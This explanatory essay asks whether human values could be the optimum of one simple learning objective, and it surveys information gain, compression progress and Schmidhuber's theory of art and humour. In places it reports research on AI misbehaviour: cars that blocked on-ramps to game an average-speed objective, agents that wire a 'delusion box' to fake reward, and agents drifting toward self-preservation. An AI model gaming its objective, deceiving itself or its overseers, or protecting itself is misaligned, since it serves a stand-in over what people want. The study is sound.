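# Whether human values can be derived as the optimum of one simple objective, such as information gain

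## The claim and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long asked whether the many things people care about come down to one thing. Hedonists argue that it is pleasure. Newer proposals, mostly from artificial intelligence research, replace pleasure with learning. Their proponents choose a quantity that a computer could in principle calculate, such as how much an agent finds out about the world, or how much more compactly it can describe what it has already seen. They argue that maximising that quantity would produce art, science, humour, variety and even human survival.

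Proponents of the claim imagine a mind that wants only to learn. They say it would do science because experiments teach it things, and make art because a good picture or tune contains patterns it has not met before. It would also keep people around, because it could learn more from them than from an empty planet. Elon Musk made the point about people in July 2023, when he predicted that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He repeated it in an October 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Years before Musk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that one learning quantity accounts for art, science and humour.

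Each of these arguments depends on the claim that these things would teach the mind more than anything else it could do. This is a claim about a maximum, so judging it requires some terms from the theory of maximisation.

### Objectives, options and optima

An objective is a rule that scores every possible outcome or course of action. U is the proposed objective, here the amount the mind learns. V is human values treated as a score, and it is high when an outcome contains much of what people care about for its own sake. Nobody knows how to write V down in full, but most of the argument only requires V to rank outcomes as better or worse.

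The feasible set contains all the options open to whoever is choosing. A cook with eggs, flour and half an hour can make pancakes but not roast lamb. The optimum is the feasible option with the highest score, so knowing the objective is not enough to identify it. If the cook gets more ingredients, the best available dinner can change even though the cook's tastes have not.

A local optimum is the best option among its near neighbours. A soup is a local optimum if a pinch more salt or a pinch less would make it worse, though a quite different dish might still be better. The global optimum is the best option in the whole feasible set, and "optimum" without a qualifier means the global one. The difference matters because a proponent who varies art and science a little, and finds that every variation teaches the mind less, has found only a local optimum.

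Most agents choose repeatedly, so they select a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a standard formulation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The agent picks a policy, the policy and the environment determine the probability of each outcome, and the policy's score is the average of the outcome scores, weighted by those probabilities. A policy with an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 therefore scores 5, and ranks below a policy that scores 6 for certain. Marklund and colleagues note that a best policy may not exist, just as there is no largest number, and assume that one does. Any claim about what a learning mind "would" do makes the same assumption.

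The proposed objectives measure learning in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Three bits settle a choice among eight, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight things, and twenty bits settle a choice among about a million. Bits also measure the length of a computer file, which is why learning things and storing them compactly are closely related.

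"Simple" can also be defined exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a program produce it without containing the whole record. Most strings are like this. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. A simple objective, then, is one that a short program can state. Its optimum can still look very different from the objective itself. The aim of chess fits in a sentence, but many books have been written about how best to achieve it. This is a large part of why the hope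 of deriving all human values from one formula is not obviously silly.

### What would have to come out

Testing the claim requires a sample of what people value. The usual choice is a list of eighteen entries from *Ethics*, by the American moral philosopher William Frankena. Some look like natural products of a wish to learn, such as "knowledge and true opinions of various kinds", "aesthetic experience", and "adventure and novelty". Others, including "mutual affection, love, friendship, cooperation" and the "just distribution of goods and evils", do not obviously follow from that wish. The remaining entries cover life and health, pleasure and happiness, truth, beauty, virtue, a well-proportioned life, power and achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace and security, and a good name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* ranks the list among the most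 comprehensive ever offered, but notes one conspicuous omission, the value some people see in wilderness and animal species.

Each item on the list is a candidate for being good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the phrase by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping someone in need is good because it meets their need, and meeting their need is good perhaps because it pleases them. At some point the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing is valued for its own sake. A proponent of the learning objective can accept that people value friendship in this way. They claim that a maximiser of learning would produce friendship anyway.

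Frankena compiled his list from candidates that philosophers had put forward, and he remarked that they overlap and that one could add more. He did not survey what people value, though Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, presents the list as things that many cultures and people seem to value. He drew no conclusion from the list's length. After going through the items, he concluded that two factors make them good: some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence.

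Frankena's reasons nonetheless count against reducing the number to one. He held that satisfactions differ in kind and have no common measure, so value can't be calculated in purely quantitative terms. If he was right, V is at best an incomplete ranking. He also held that knowledge has no value in itself unless someone experiences it with some enjoyment. On that view, a machine that learned an enormous amount without enjoying any of it would have produced nothing good in itself, however high its U.

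### Three statements that sound alike

Arguments for a favourite objective tend to slide between three different statements.

- Contribution: doing what people value raises U.
- Correlation: V and U tend to go together, so that options high on one are usually high on the other.
- Optimality: V is the optimum of U, meaning that the option with the highest U is also the best by V.

Only optimality determines what a maximiser of U would do. The table lists five options for an imaginary learning mind, with invented scores out of ten.

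| What the mind does | U (how much it learns) | V (how good the result is) |
|---|---|---|
| Sits in a dark, silent room | 0 | 0 |
| Watches the weather | 2 | 2 |
| Makes art | 5 | 7 |
| Does science together with people | 7 | 9 |
| Solves puzzles that a machine churns out without end | 8 | 2 |

Contribution holds because a mind that leaves the dark room to make art or do science learns more. Correlation also holds. The correlation between the columns across the five rows is about 0.59, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would mean none. Optimality fails because the mind picks the puzzles, which people would value about as much as watching the weather.

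Freedom and happiness are a less artificial example. As Arbital points out, giving people a little more freedom often makes them a little happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness and could make only small changes to the world might well increase freedom. A powerful agent with the same objective might instead make a vast number of brains and set each to maximum happiness, because that would produce more happiness than a free society would.

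Two correlated quantities can diverge at their extremes even when nobody is gaming either one. *Why the tails come apart* starts with basketball, where height helps a great deal, yet thousands of American men taller than the average professional are not in the league. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these two traits are independent. Ten people might be four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 might be three above. The ten will probably have about average conscientiousness. Among the 500, around a dozen will be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness as well, and they will be richer than a typical member of the ten. So the richest person is probably not the most intelligent, even though wealth and intelligence are correlated.

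In that model the damage is mild, since the cleverest people are still much richer than average. It can be far worse when a maximiser searches for high scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The real goal (V) was to keep everyone's total commuting time down, and the stand-in (U) was average speed. In ordinary driving the two correlate clearly. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway flowed freely while everyone behind them sat still. On the commuting score, where closer to zero is better, ordinary driving scored about −2,280 and the speed-maximising cars about −57,380. Cars trained on commuting time scored −930.

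Optimality is sometimes true. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies how a goal and a measure of it can behave as someone pushes the measure up. In one case, the measure stays informative throughout and the goal reaches its maximum. A proponent's objective may behave this way, but examples of art and science raising U, however many there are, are no evidence that it does, because they support only contribution and perhaps correlation.

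### Where values came from and what a maximiser would make

A second confusion is about what U is supposed to explain. An origin claim is that people came to value art, jokes and discovery because of U, perhaps because a brain that enjoys learning served our ancestors well. A target claim is about what would happen if something powerful set out to maximise U now.

An objective can explain why people value something even if maximizing it would not produce the things they value, and the reverse is also possible. People probably like sweet things because sugar supplied calories when calories were scarce, but a machine built to deliver as many calories as possible would make syrup rather than pastries. Conversely, a publisher that cared only about profit might print the finest poetry of its age, but that would not mean people love poems because poems earn publishers money.

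Two accounts of Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, show how easily the origin and target claims can be confused. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he proposed gain in compression as "the best and most moral utility function for an AI", which is a target claim. The New Atlantis's live blog (2009) described a talk about how human minds work, with a person treated as a computer that stores a lifetime of sensory input, and recorded no recommendation about what an AI's goal should be. The blogger may have missed something, so this does not show that Arbital is wrong. But the two claims need different evidence. Experiments on people bear on the origin claim but only indirectly on the target claim, which depends on which feasible option scores highest on U. An outlandish option that scores higher than art and science can refute the target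 claim without affecting the origin claim.

### The option nobody listed

Without the puzzles, the table has four options, and doing science with people ranks first in both columns. Someone who had considered only those four would have ranked them correctly but still wrongly predicted what the mind would do.

Arbital calls the missing row an unforeseen maximum, meaning an option that scores higher on U than the one U's proponent had in mind, but is worse by V. In the standard example, a designer tells a machine to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The machine could produce many more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

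The proponent considers a set of policies, N, and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U. Since π₁ is also good by V, the proponent concludes that a maximiser of U would be good to have. But the maximiser searches a larger set, M, which contains π₁ and may also contain a policy π₀ that has a higher expected U and that the proponent never considered. If it does, the maximiser will reject π₁, however much worse its choice is by V. Adding options can never lower the highest expected U available, but the option that achieves it may have any value of V.

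None of this proves that a bad π₀ exists for any particular objective. A critic has to produce one, or give a general reason to expect one. But the proponent has the harder task of showing that no policy in M scores higher than π₁, including policies nobody has described, and a single higher-scoring policy refutes the claim. N is also not a fair sample of M. Arbital suggests that people asked for ways to produce smiles think first of ways they would like, and skip the weird ones. If so, almost every policy in N is high in V whatever its U, and we learn very little from finding that the one with the highest U is nice.

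How much this matters depends on how far the maximiser can search. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there harmlessly, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A mildly curious mind and a very capable one might therefore behave quite differently with the same U. The traffic simulator shows the effect on a small scale. Laidlaw and colleagues kept average speed as the objective but penalised the cars for straying from the situations that ordinary driving produces. At the best setting of the penalty, the commuting score was about −1,150, roughly twice as good as ordinary driving.

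## How curiosity is measured, and what each measure rewards most

The table of options has a single column for "how much it learns", but researchers measure learning in at least four ways: surprise, prediction error, information gain and compression progress. In ordinary situations these mostly rise and fall together, because an unfamiliar place tends to be surprising, hard to predict and full of things to find out. But they have very different optima. For example, an agent that maximises surprise would do very well by watching static.

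### Surprise and prediction error

Surprise is how improbable an observation was, measured in bits. If the agent gave an observation o the probability p(o), then

surprise = −log₂ p(o)

A certainty carries no surprise, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Engineers often use prediction error instead. The agent predicts its next camera image as a list of numbers, and its reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual image. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a special case of surprise, in which the agent's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess.

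Neither measure distinguishes what the agent has yet to learn from what nobody could learn. Burda and colleagues point out that when events are random, even an agent with a perfect model of them keeps receiving a reward equal to their entropy, or average surprise. An agent that maximises this reward should therefore find the most random source within reach and stay there. A fair die yields 2.58 bits per throw, compared with 1 for a fair coin, and a screen with thousands of independently flickering dots yields more than either.

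Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction error. He writes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that this approach optimistically assumed a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. The assumption fails for noise, and in 1991 he began rewarding the improvement instead of the error. He also describes two test cases for any measure of curiosity. An agent that always stays in the dark soon predicts everything it sees, while an agent in front of white noise can never predict what it will see. Both should be bored, because neither can get any better at describing what it sees. A reward for prediction error is rightly low in the dark, but it stays high in front of white noise.

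### Information gain

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, which statisticians call the prior. After an observation it updates them by Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are the posterior. Writing θ for a hypothesis,

information gain = Σ p(θ | o) log₂ [ p(θ | o) / p(θ) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The gain is zero if the beliefs stay put, and it is never negative. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed averaging this quantity over the possible results of an experiment, to measure how much the experiment would teach. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, derive an equivalent form of the average, which is easier to interpret:

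expected gain = expected surprise − expected surprise for someone who already knows which hypothesis is true

The second term is noise, the surprise that remains when there is nothing left to find out, so information gain is surprise minus noise.

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with even odds. The chance of heads on the first toss is ¾. Tails would prove the coin fair, a gain of 1 bit. Heads would only raise the probability of the two-headed coin from ½ to ⅔, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The expected gain is ¾ × 0.08 + ¼ × 1, or about 0.31 bits. The other formula gives the same result. The expected surprise of the toss is 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would still face 1 bit of expected surprise if it were fair and none if it were two-headed, an average of 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.81 − 0.5, is 0.31 bits.

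Now the agent has a second coin, which it knows to be fair. The table gives each coin's expected totals in bits.

| Tosses | Surprise, mystery coin | Information gain, mystery coin | Surprise, fair coin | Information gain, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0 |

A surprise maximiser picks the fair coin and tosses it for ever, because each toss yields one bit of surprise. An information-gain maximiser picks the mystery coin, but once that coin has come up tails, there is nothing more to learn from either coin.

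Information gain takes no account of whether beliefs move towards the truth. Suppose the mystery coin is fair but happens to land heads five times running. The agent is now about 97% sure that the coin is two-headed, so it has gained 0.80 bits by moving towards a false belief. If the sixth toss is tails, it adds about 5 bits because it overturns a near-certainty, yet the agent's final beliefs are only 1 bit away from where they started. Sun and colleagues point out that gains add up only in expectation. In a simulation with a thousand samples, they found that the sum of the individual gains climbed steadily while the distance from the starting beliefs went up and down. An honest agent can't exploit this difference, because by its own probabilities the sum and the distance have the same average.

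### Compression progress

Compression progress counts the bits an agent saves in storing its past observations when it finds a better description of them. *Driven by Compression Progress* defines it with two programs, each of which reproduces the agent's whole history h. If C(p, h) is the length of program p in bits, the reward for replacing an old program with a new one is

compression progress = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

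Both programs must reproduce the same history, because otherwise an agent that had just recorded a lot of new data would seem to have got worse at compressing. Schmidhuber also gives a version that counts running time as well as program length, in which halving the running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit.

Compression progress and information gain can assign very different values to the same discovery. Suppose an agent has stored a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, using one bit per toss. When it notices the bias, it can give long runs of heads a short code and shrink the record to about 469,000 bits, which is compression progress of about 531,000 bits. If the agent began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, its information gain about the bias from the same tosses is about 10 bits.

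Most of the difference comes from the size of the archive. An agent that noticed the bias after a hundred tosses would have saved about 50 bits at most, and later tosses would have added almost no reward, because it would have compressed them well from the start. A maximiser therefore benefits from having a large, regular and badly understood archive before it discovers the regularity. In Schmidhuber's design, the part of the agent that chooses actions doesn't control the part that improves the compressor, so the agent can't decide to stay ignorant. But it does choose what data to collect, and critics use an example about encryption to exploit this.

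Compression progress also rewards an agent for finding patterns in data it already has. The digits of π look random to any learner that only counts how often each digit follows the others, but a short program can print them all. An agent that has stored a long list of those digits could find the program and save nearly all the space the list takes up. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain no information this way, because the formula for information gain assumes that it has already worked out all the consequences of its hypotheses. Compression progress is therefore a better candidate than information gain for a proponent who wants to derive pure mathematics from the objective.

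Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, conclude that the measures overlap but that none contains the others. For instance, information gain usually ignores the length of the agent's model, which compression progress has to include. They also distinguish three kinds of new data. The data may be noise relative to what the agent has stored, in which case it only adds to what the agent has to store. It may have a pattern of its own, which saves some bits locally. Or it may reveal a shorter description of things the agent had already stored, as a grammar book would for someone with a shelf of texts in an unknown language. They regard data of this last kind as interesting in context.

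### How much there is to learn

Information gain has a ceiling. Knowing the hypothesis reduces uncertainty about the observations by exactly as much as the observations reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis, so the expected gain can also be written the other way round. Treat everything the agent will ever see as one long observation, and write H for entropy. Then

expected total gain = H(prior) − expected H(posterior)

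Entropy is never negative when the hypotheses are discrete, so the expected total can't exceed H(prior), the agent's uncertainty at the start. This holds for every policy, however long the agent lives. The mystery coin starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so its column in the table approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this ceiling in a proof. Its agent pursues an ordinary reward but sometimes explores instead, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. The agent's hypotheses are all the environments a computer could simulate, and the prior probability of each falls with its Kolmogorov complexity. It falls slightly faster than in the usual formula, so that the prior has finite entropy. Because the agent has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring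 shrinks to zero, leaving it to pursue its reward.

Under the same prior, an agent that becomes certain of an environment with prior probability w gains log₂(1/w) bits of information, which is roughly K. If a ten-thousand-bit program could state the laws behind everything the agent observes, the agent would gain about ten thousand bits by learning them completely. A fair coin tossed once a second produces that many bits of surprise in under three hours.

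Cohen and colleagues' agent has a reward to go back to when its curiosity runs out, but an agent that only wants to learn does not. Once nothing is left to learn, every policy adds zero to U, so making art scores the same as sitting in the dark, and keeping people alive scores the same as letting them die. The agent's choice then has to depend on something other than the objective, such as the order in which its code lists the options.

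The period before the tie may be worse. After ten heads in a row from the mystery coin, the expected gain from an eleventh toss is about 0.005 bits. To get even that little, a pure maximiser would sacrifice anything that taught it nothing. A person in the same position would say that they had learned enough about the coin, but U contains no such judgement.

The ceiling disappears if the coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, because the prior no longer has finite entropy. Sun and colleagues show that the expected total then grows without limit, logarithmically with the number of tosses. A million tosses yield about 9 bits in total, and each further doubling adds about half a bit. They also construct an endless row of slot machines, each with more possible outcomes than the last, so that the first pull of each new machine yields more information than the first pull of the one before. If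 new machines become available fast enough, the expected total is infinite even for an agent that discounts future learning. The objective then no longer ranks policies, and the usual assumption that a best policy exists is false.

The ceiling holds only if beliefs change solely through observation. A self-modifying agent might also exceed it by erasing parts of its memory and learning the same facts again. If its score were the sum of its gains, it could raise the score without limit by relearning them. A score that compared only the agent's first and last beliefs would not reward this.

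### The laws of the world or its hidden state

All these results depend on what the agent's hypotheses are about, even when the observations and the formula stay the same. If the agent knows the coin is fair and its hypotheses are about the kind of coin, a toss teaches it nothing. If its hypotheses are instead about the sequence of results, as if every future toss were already written on a hidden tape, each toss reveals one entry and yields exactly 1 bit of information gain. A tape with n entries holds n bits of uncertainty, so with an endless tape the total information gain has no upper limit.

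The difference comes from the noise term, which is the surprise that would remain for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Information gain subtracts this term from the total surprise. If the hypotheses cover only the laws of the world, that person still can't predict the toss, so the whole bit is noise and information gain is zero. If they also cover the world's hidden state, including the tape, that person can predict everything. The noise term is then zero, so information gain equals surprise, and fresh random numbers count as knowledge.

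Researchers measure information gain both over a fixed set of hypotheses and over latent variables, which are hidden quantities the model infers from its data, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber list versions of each. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of theoretical agents, credits Orseau with the view that knowledge is an objective quantity once a model class and prior are chosen. That choice matters a great deal because it determines whether an agent that maximises knowledge ignores a random-number generator or fixates on it.

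The choice between rewarding knowledge of laws and rewarding knowledge of hidden state creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes that a learning machine would find people valuable. What a particular person dreamt last night is part of the hidden state of the world. An agent rewarded only for learning laws has no use for it, except as evidence about how brains work. If the agent is rewarded for learning hidden state, the dream does count, but random digits earn just as much reward per bit and are much easier to produce. A proponent could list the hidden facts that count, including dreams and excluding random digits. The agent's good behaviour would then depend partly on that list, which would come from the proponent's own sense of what is worth knowing.

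### Agents built to seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) presents a complete design for an agent that pursues information gain, as a midpoint between two earlier ideas, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts the future by weighing every program that fits the past, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, adds a reward and picks the actions it expects to earn the most of it. Orseau's agent uses the same programs but seeks information instead of reward, so it needs no teacher to tell it what is good.

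In the 2011 design, each program is a candidate model of the whole environment and predicts exactly what the agent will see after each action. A wrong prediction eliminates the program. The agent acts to eliminate as much of the programs' total weight as it can, so it seeks the observations it is least able to predict. This works in a deterministic world, where every observation rules something out. It fails when there is noise, for the reason the hidden tape illustrates. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said the agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

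*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed the design by letting each hypothesis predict probabilities instead of definite outcomes. The expected gain from an action is the average distance between each hypothesis's forecast and the agent's overall forecast (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). If every hypothesis gives the same forecast of static on the screen, the distance is zero and so is the reward. Orseau and colleagues prove that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids inescapable traps, where it might never learn anything again.

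In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether agents like these would cheat if given a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent writes, so the agent can choose what it observes. An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest reward for ever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it could otherwise expect half the maximum reward, a probability of two thirds is enough. An agent with a goal programs the box to show the goal achieved, because its goal refers only to what it observes. An agent that maximises correct predictions programs a repetitive sequence, which is as easy to predict as a dark room.

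The knowledge seeker learns nothing new from the box's output because it wrote the program, and while the box is running it can't study the more complicated world behind it. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", and that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial objective of which this is true, though he was not certain. Ring and Orseau argue, but do not prove, that an optimal knowledge seeker would not use the box consistently. The box also runs only programs the agent has written. The 2011 agent would be fooled by a source of noise, which supplies something the agent did not write.

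Resistance to cheating is an advantage if the objective is a good one. It makes the agent pursue U itself rather than a substitute, but it doesn't affect whether the optimum of U is high in V. If the optimum is bad, an agent that cheats by retreating into a box may even be safer, provided it leaves the rest of the world alone. Ring and Orseau give some reason to doubt that it would. When they let the environment alter the agent's code, they found that the reward maximiser came to behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge seeker also protects itself, because it has to stay intelligent to go on learning, and it has a standing reason to keep experimenting on everything around it.

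### Curiosity in video games

These theoretical agents need unlimited computing power. Even in a small, fully specified world, Sun and colleagues' exact method for planning exploration quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering a trillion sequences. Working systems use approximations, and for many years they were tested mainly on video games.

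Burda and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of learning from curiosity alone. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. The agents saw the screen and received a reward for prediction error, but no points and no signal that a game had ended. The experimenters used the game score only to measure how well the agents had played.

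Many of the agents played surprisingly well. One version, which concentrated on the parts of the screen that its actions affected, scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and a simpler version did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

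Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, shows how this can happen. As the agent removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors also scores points. It also learns to stay alive, because losing its last life brings back the original wall, which it has seen many times and can predict easily. According to the researchers, this predictability is the only reason their agents avoid dying.

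Random play is a low bar, however, and the curious agents could do worse than that in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Pong, the agent learned to maximise the number of times the ball bounced, which isn't how to win. Its score levelled off while the games grew longer. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the software running the game broke down and began flashing random background colours.

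Burda and colleagues suggest that the successes come from how games are designed, which limits what one can infer from them. Designers keep players interested by leading them through a sequence of new challenges. A player who does well sees a new level, while one who does badly goes back to the start, so score and novelty go together by design. They add that architects and gardeners do something similar. In the terms used for the imaginary learning mind, the study found that U and V were correlated in worlds whose makers had built that correlation in. The feasible set was also very small. An agent could not build a noise generator with a joystick, and few designers would include one for the player to watch.

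The researchers had not seen their agents get stuck on noise in any of the games, so they added a source of noise to a maze. The maze had nine rooms and a reward only in the farthest. Before the change, agents without curiosity never found the reward, whereas agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The reward for reaching the goal gave these agents a reason to leave the television, which an agent with curiosity as its only objective would not have had.

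Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem and have known about it since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Another was to ignore whatever the agent can't affect, but that fails if the agent can change the channel with a remote control. Rewarding rarely visited situations works in small grid worlds, where a program can count the visits, but becomes impractical when almost every situation is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several methods in another maze with a television. Only one of the curious agents did better than a learner with no curiosity reward, by 0.9 to 0.85. That agent had an extra component that learned to reproduce its surprises, which reduced its reward for watching the screen. A theoretical solution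 had existed for ten years, but the approximations that need less computation still had trouble with the problem.

### Machines that choose their own lessons

These measures have a new use in training language models. A model that trains on its own output without any selection tends to collapse, meaning that its writing becomes poorer and less varied. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a system meant to improve itself indefinitely needs a way to pick out material that is both new to it and learnable. Compression progress identifies such material, but only after the system has trained on it. They therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress.

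Discovery can be modelled as a program's search for ever shorter descriptions of some data. As the program spends more computing time, its best description shrinks in sudden drops, each of which is a discovery. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, the chance of another drop provably falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer, including a cellular automaton and a deliberately minimal programming language, showed the same trend. A learner should therefore keep working where discoveries have been recent and give up on what has long been stagnant. This helps the learner spend its effort well, but it leaves open what the learner would end up studying.

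Other researchers let a language model judge what is interesting, on the theory that it has absorbed human taste from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they doubt that it will work for a machine that goes beyond what people know. People and current AI systems learn differently and start from different knowledge, so a machine may learn nothing from something that teaches a person a lot. They accept that all general intelligences may eventually find the same things interesting, but they don't assume it. Their doubt matters for the claim that human values can be derived from one simple objective, since Schmidhuber is the best-known advocate of one such objective, compression progress. A machine that consults a model of human taste may well choose what people would choose, but human values were then among its inputs. If it followed its own compression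 progress instead, it would share people's interests only if it happened to learn the most from the same things.

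## Schmidhuber's derivation of art, science and humour from compression progress

Schmidhuber thinks people already pursue their own compression progress. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, he argues that this one drive explains essential aspects of science, art, music and humour, which he calls its by-products.

### The premises

Schmidhuber's argument starts with an agent that stores its whole history of observations and actions, because that history is its only basis for knowing anything about the world. He thinks people could do this too, and estimates that half the brain's storage could hold a lifetime of sensory input at roughly the data rate of a watchable film.

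The agent spends some of its computing time looking for shorter descriptions of this record. A shorter description usually exploits a regularity, and past regularities help predict the future, so an agent that compresses its record comes to understand the world better. Its reward is compression progress, so it learns to seek out or make things whose patterns it does not yet know but can learn.

Schmidhuber argues that curiosity should be built into agents from the start because real agents have limited computing power and may go a long time without any outside reward. He accepts that an ideal learner would find out for itself when curiosity helps with the outside problems most agents have to solve. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent.

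The agent's total reward therefore has two parts, one from outside and one from compression progress, which Schmidhuber suggests adding together. So even on his account, people do not care about compression progress alone. He explicitly leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. He also does not derive much of Frankena's list, including health, friendship and the just distribution of goods. He offers to derive only the part of V concerning the pleasure of finding things out.

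### Beauty, music, jokes and physics

Schmidhuber defines beauty as simplicity for a particular observer. Among things the observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one that the observer can describe in the fewest bits. Without the restriction to comparable things, a blank wall would count as more beautiful than any painting. A brain that stores faces as departures from an average face needs few bits for a face close to the average, so it should find that face beautiful. He thinks this is also why many people like faces similar to their own, since what they see in the mirror shapes their average.

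Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* defines interest as the change in beauty from one moment to the next, which is compression progress on a single item. Something beautiful can therefore still be boring if its beauty isn't changing.

Suppose a listener needs 6,000 bits to store a new song, and 3,500 after noticing how the chorus repeats. The 2,500 bits saved measure how interesting the song is. A song the listener has played fifty times might need only 400 bits, which makes it more beautiful than the new one, but it is no longer interesting because the number has stopped falling. A piece with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality might stay at 6,000 bits and be uninteresting too. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why people who have studied its rules tend to like it more.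 Earlier theorists, such as the mathematician George Birkhoff in 1933, had looked for an ideal ratio of order to complexity in the artwork itself. Schmidhuber doesn't need one, because his measure depends on what the observer knows and how they learn.

Artists get the same reward by making patterns. Schmidhuber made one drawing entirely from arcs of circles whose sizes and positions follow a short rule, and it took him thousands of frustrating attempts to find a satisfactory arrangement. Physicists get the reward by doing experiments. Newton's law of gravity is short code that compresses the record of every falling apple, and general relativity allows further compression because it explains observations that Newton's law got slightly wrong. Schmidhuber thinks the main difference between art and science is that scientists can state the regularity they have found, whereas someone who enjoys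 a painting may be unable to say what has become simpler.

Schmidhuber's example of a joke is the statement that organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects another F needs extra bits to store "mating". A moment later the reader sees how the word fits, and storing it takes fewer bits. According to Schmidhuber, the few bits saved are the fun. A string of random letters would be just as unexpected, but it would not be funny because the reader could not learn to compress it. He gives the same explanation for his own grin when he learned to juggle, and for his small daughter's when she first stood up.

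### How well the examples fit

In each of these examples, people enjoy something that involves learning a pattern. This supports the claim that compression progress contributes to what people value. It does not show that what people value maximizes it, because Schmidhuber does not compare these activities with other ways of making compression progress.

People often don't enjoy larger amounts of compression progress more than smaller ones, though they should if compression progress is what they enjoy. Jewellers grade diamonds by the "four Cs": cut, colour, clarity and carat. Someone who lists them as cut, colour, clarity and weight sets up the same expectation as the joke about the F's and breaks it in the same way. The reader saves about as many bits on realising that a carat is a unit of weight, but nobody laughs. The joke is funny because the missing F-word is rude, which has nothing to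 do with compression.

Physics is Schmidhuber's best case, because looking for laws is a search for shorter descriptions. But even in physics, the number of bits saved is a poor guide to how much people care about a discovery. Before Einstein, Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than astronomers could explain. Einstein's correction saves a few bits per observation, and almost nothing in the sensory record of anyone who isn't an astronomer. By contrast, an engineer who improves a video format can save billions of bits on a single film.

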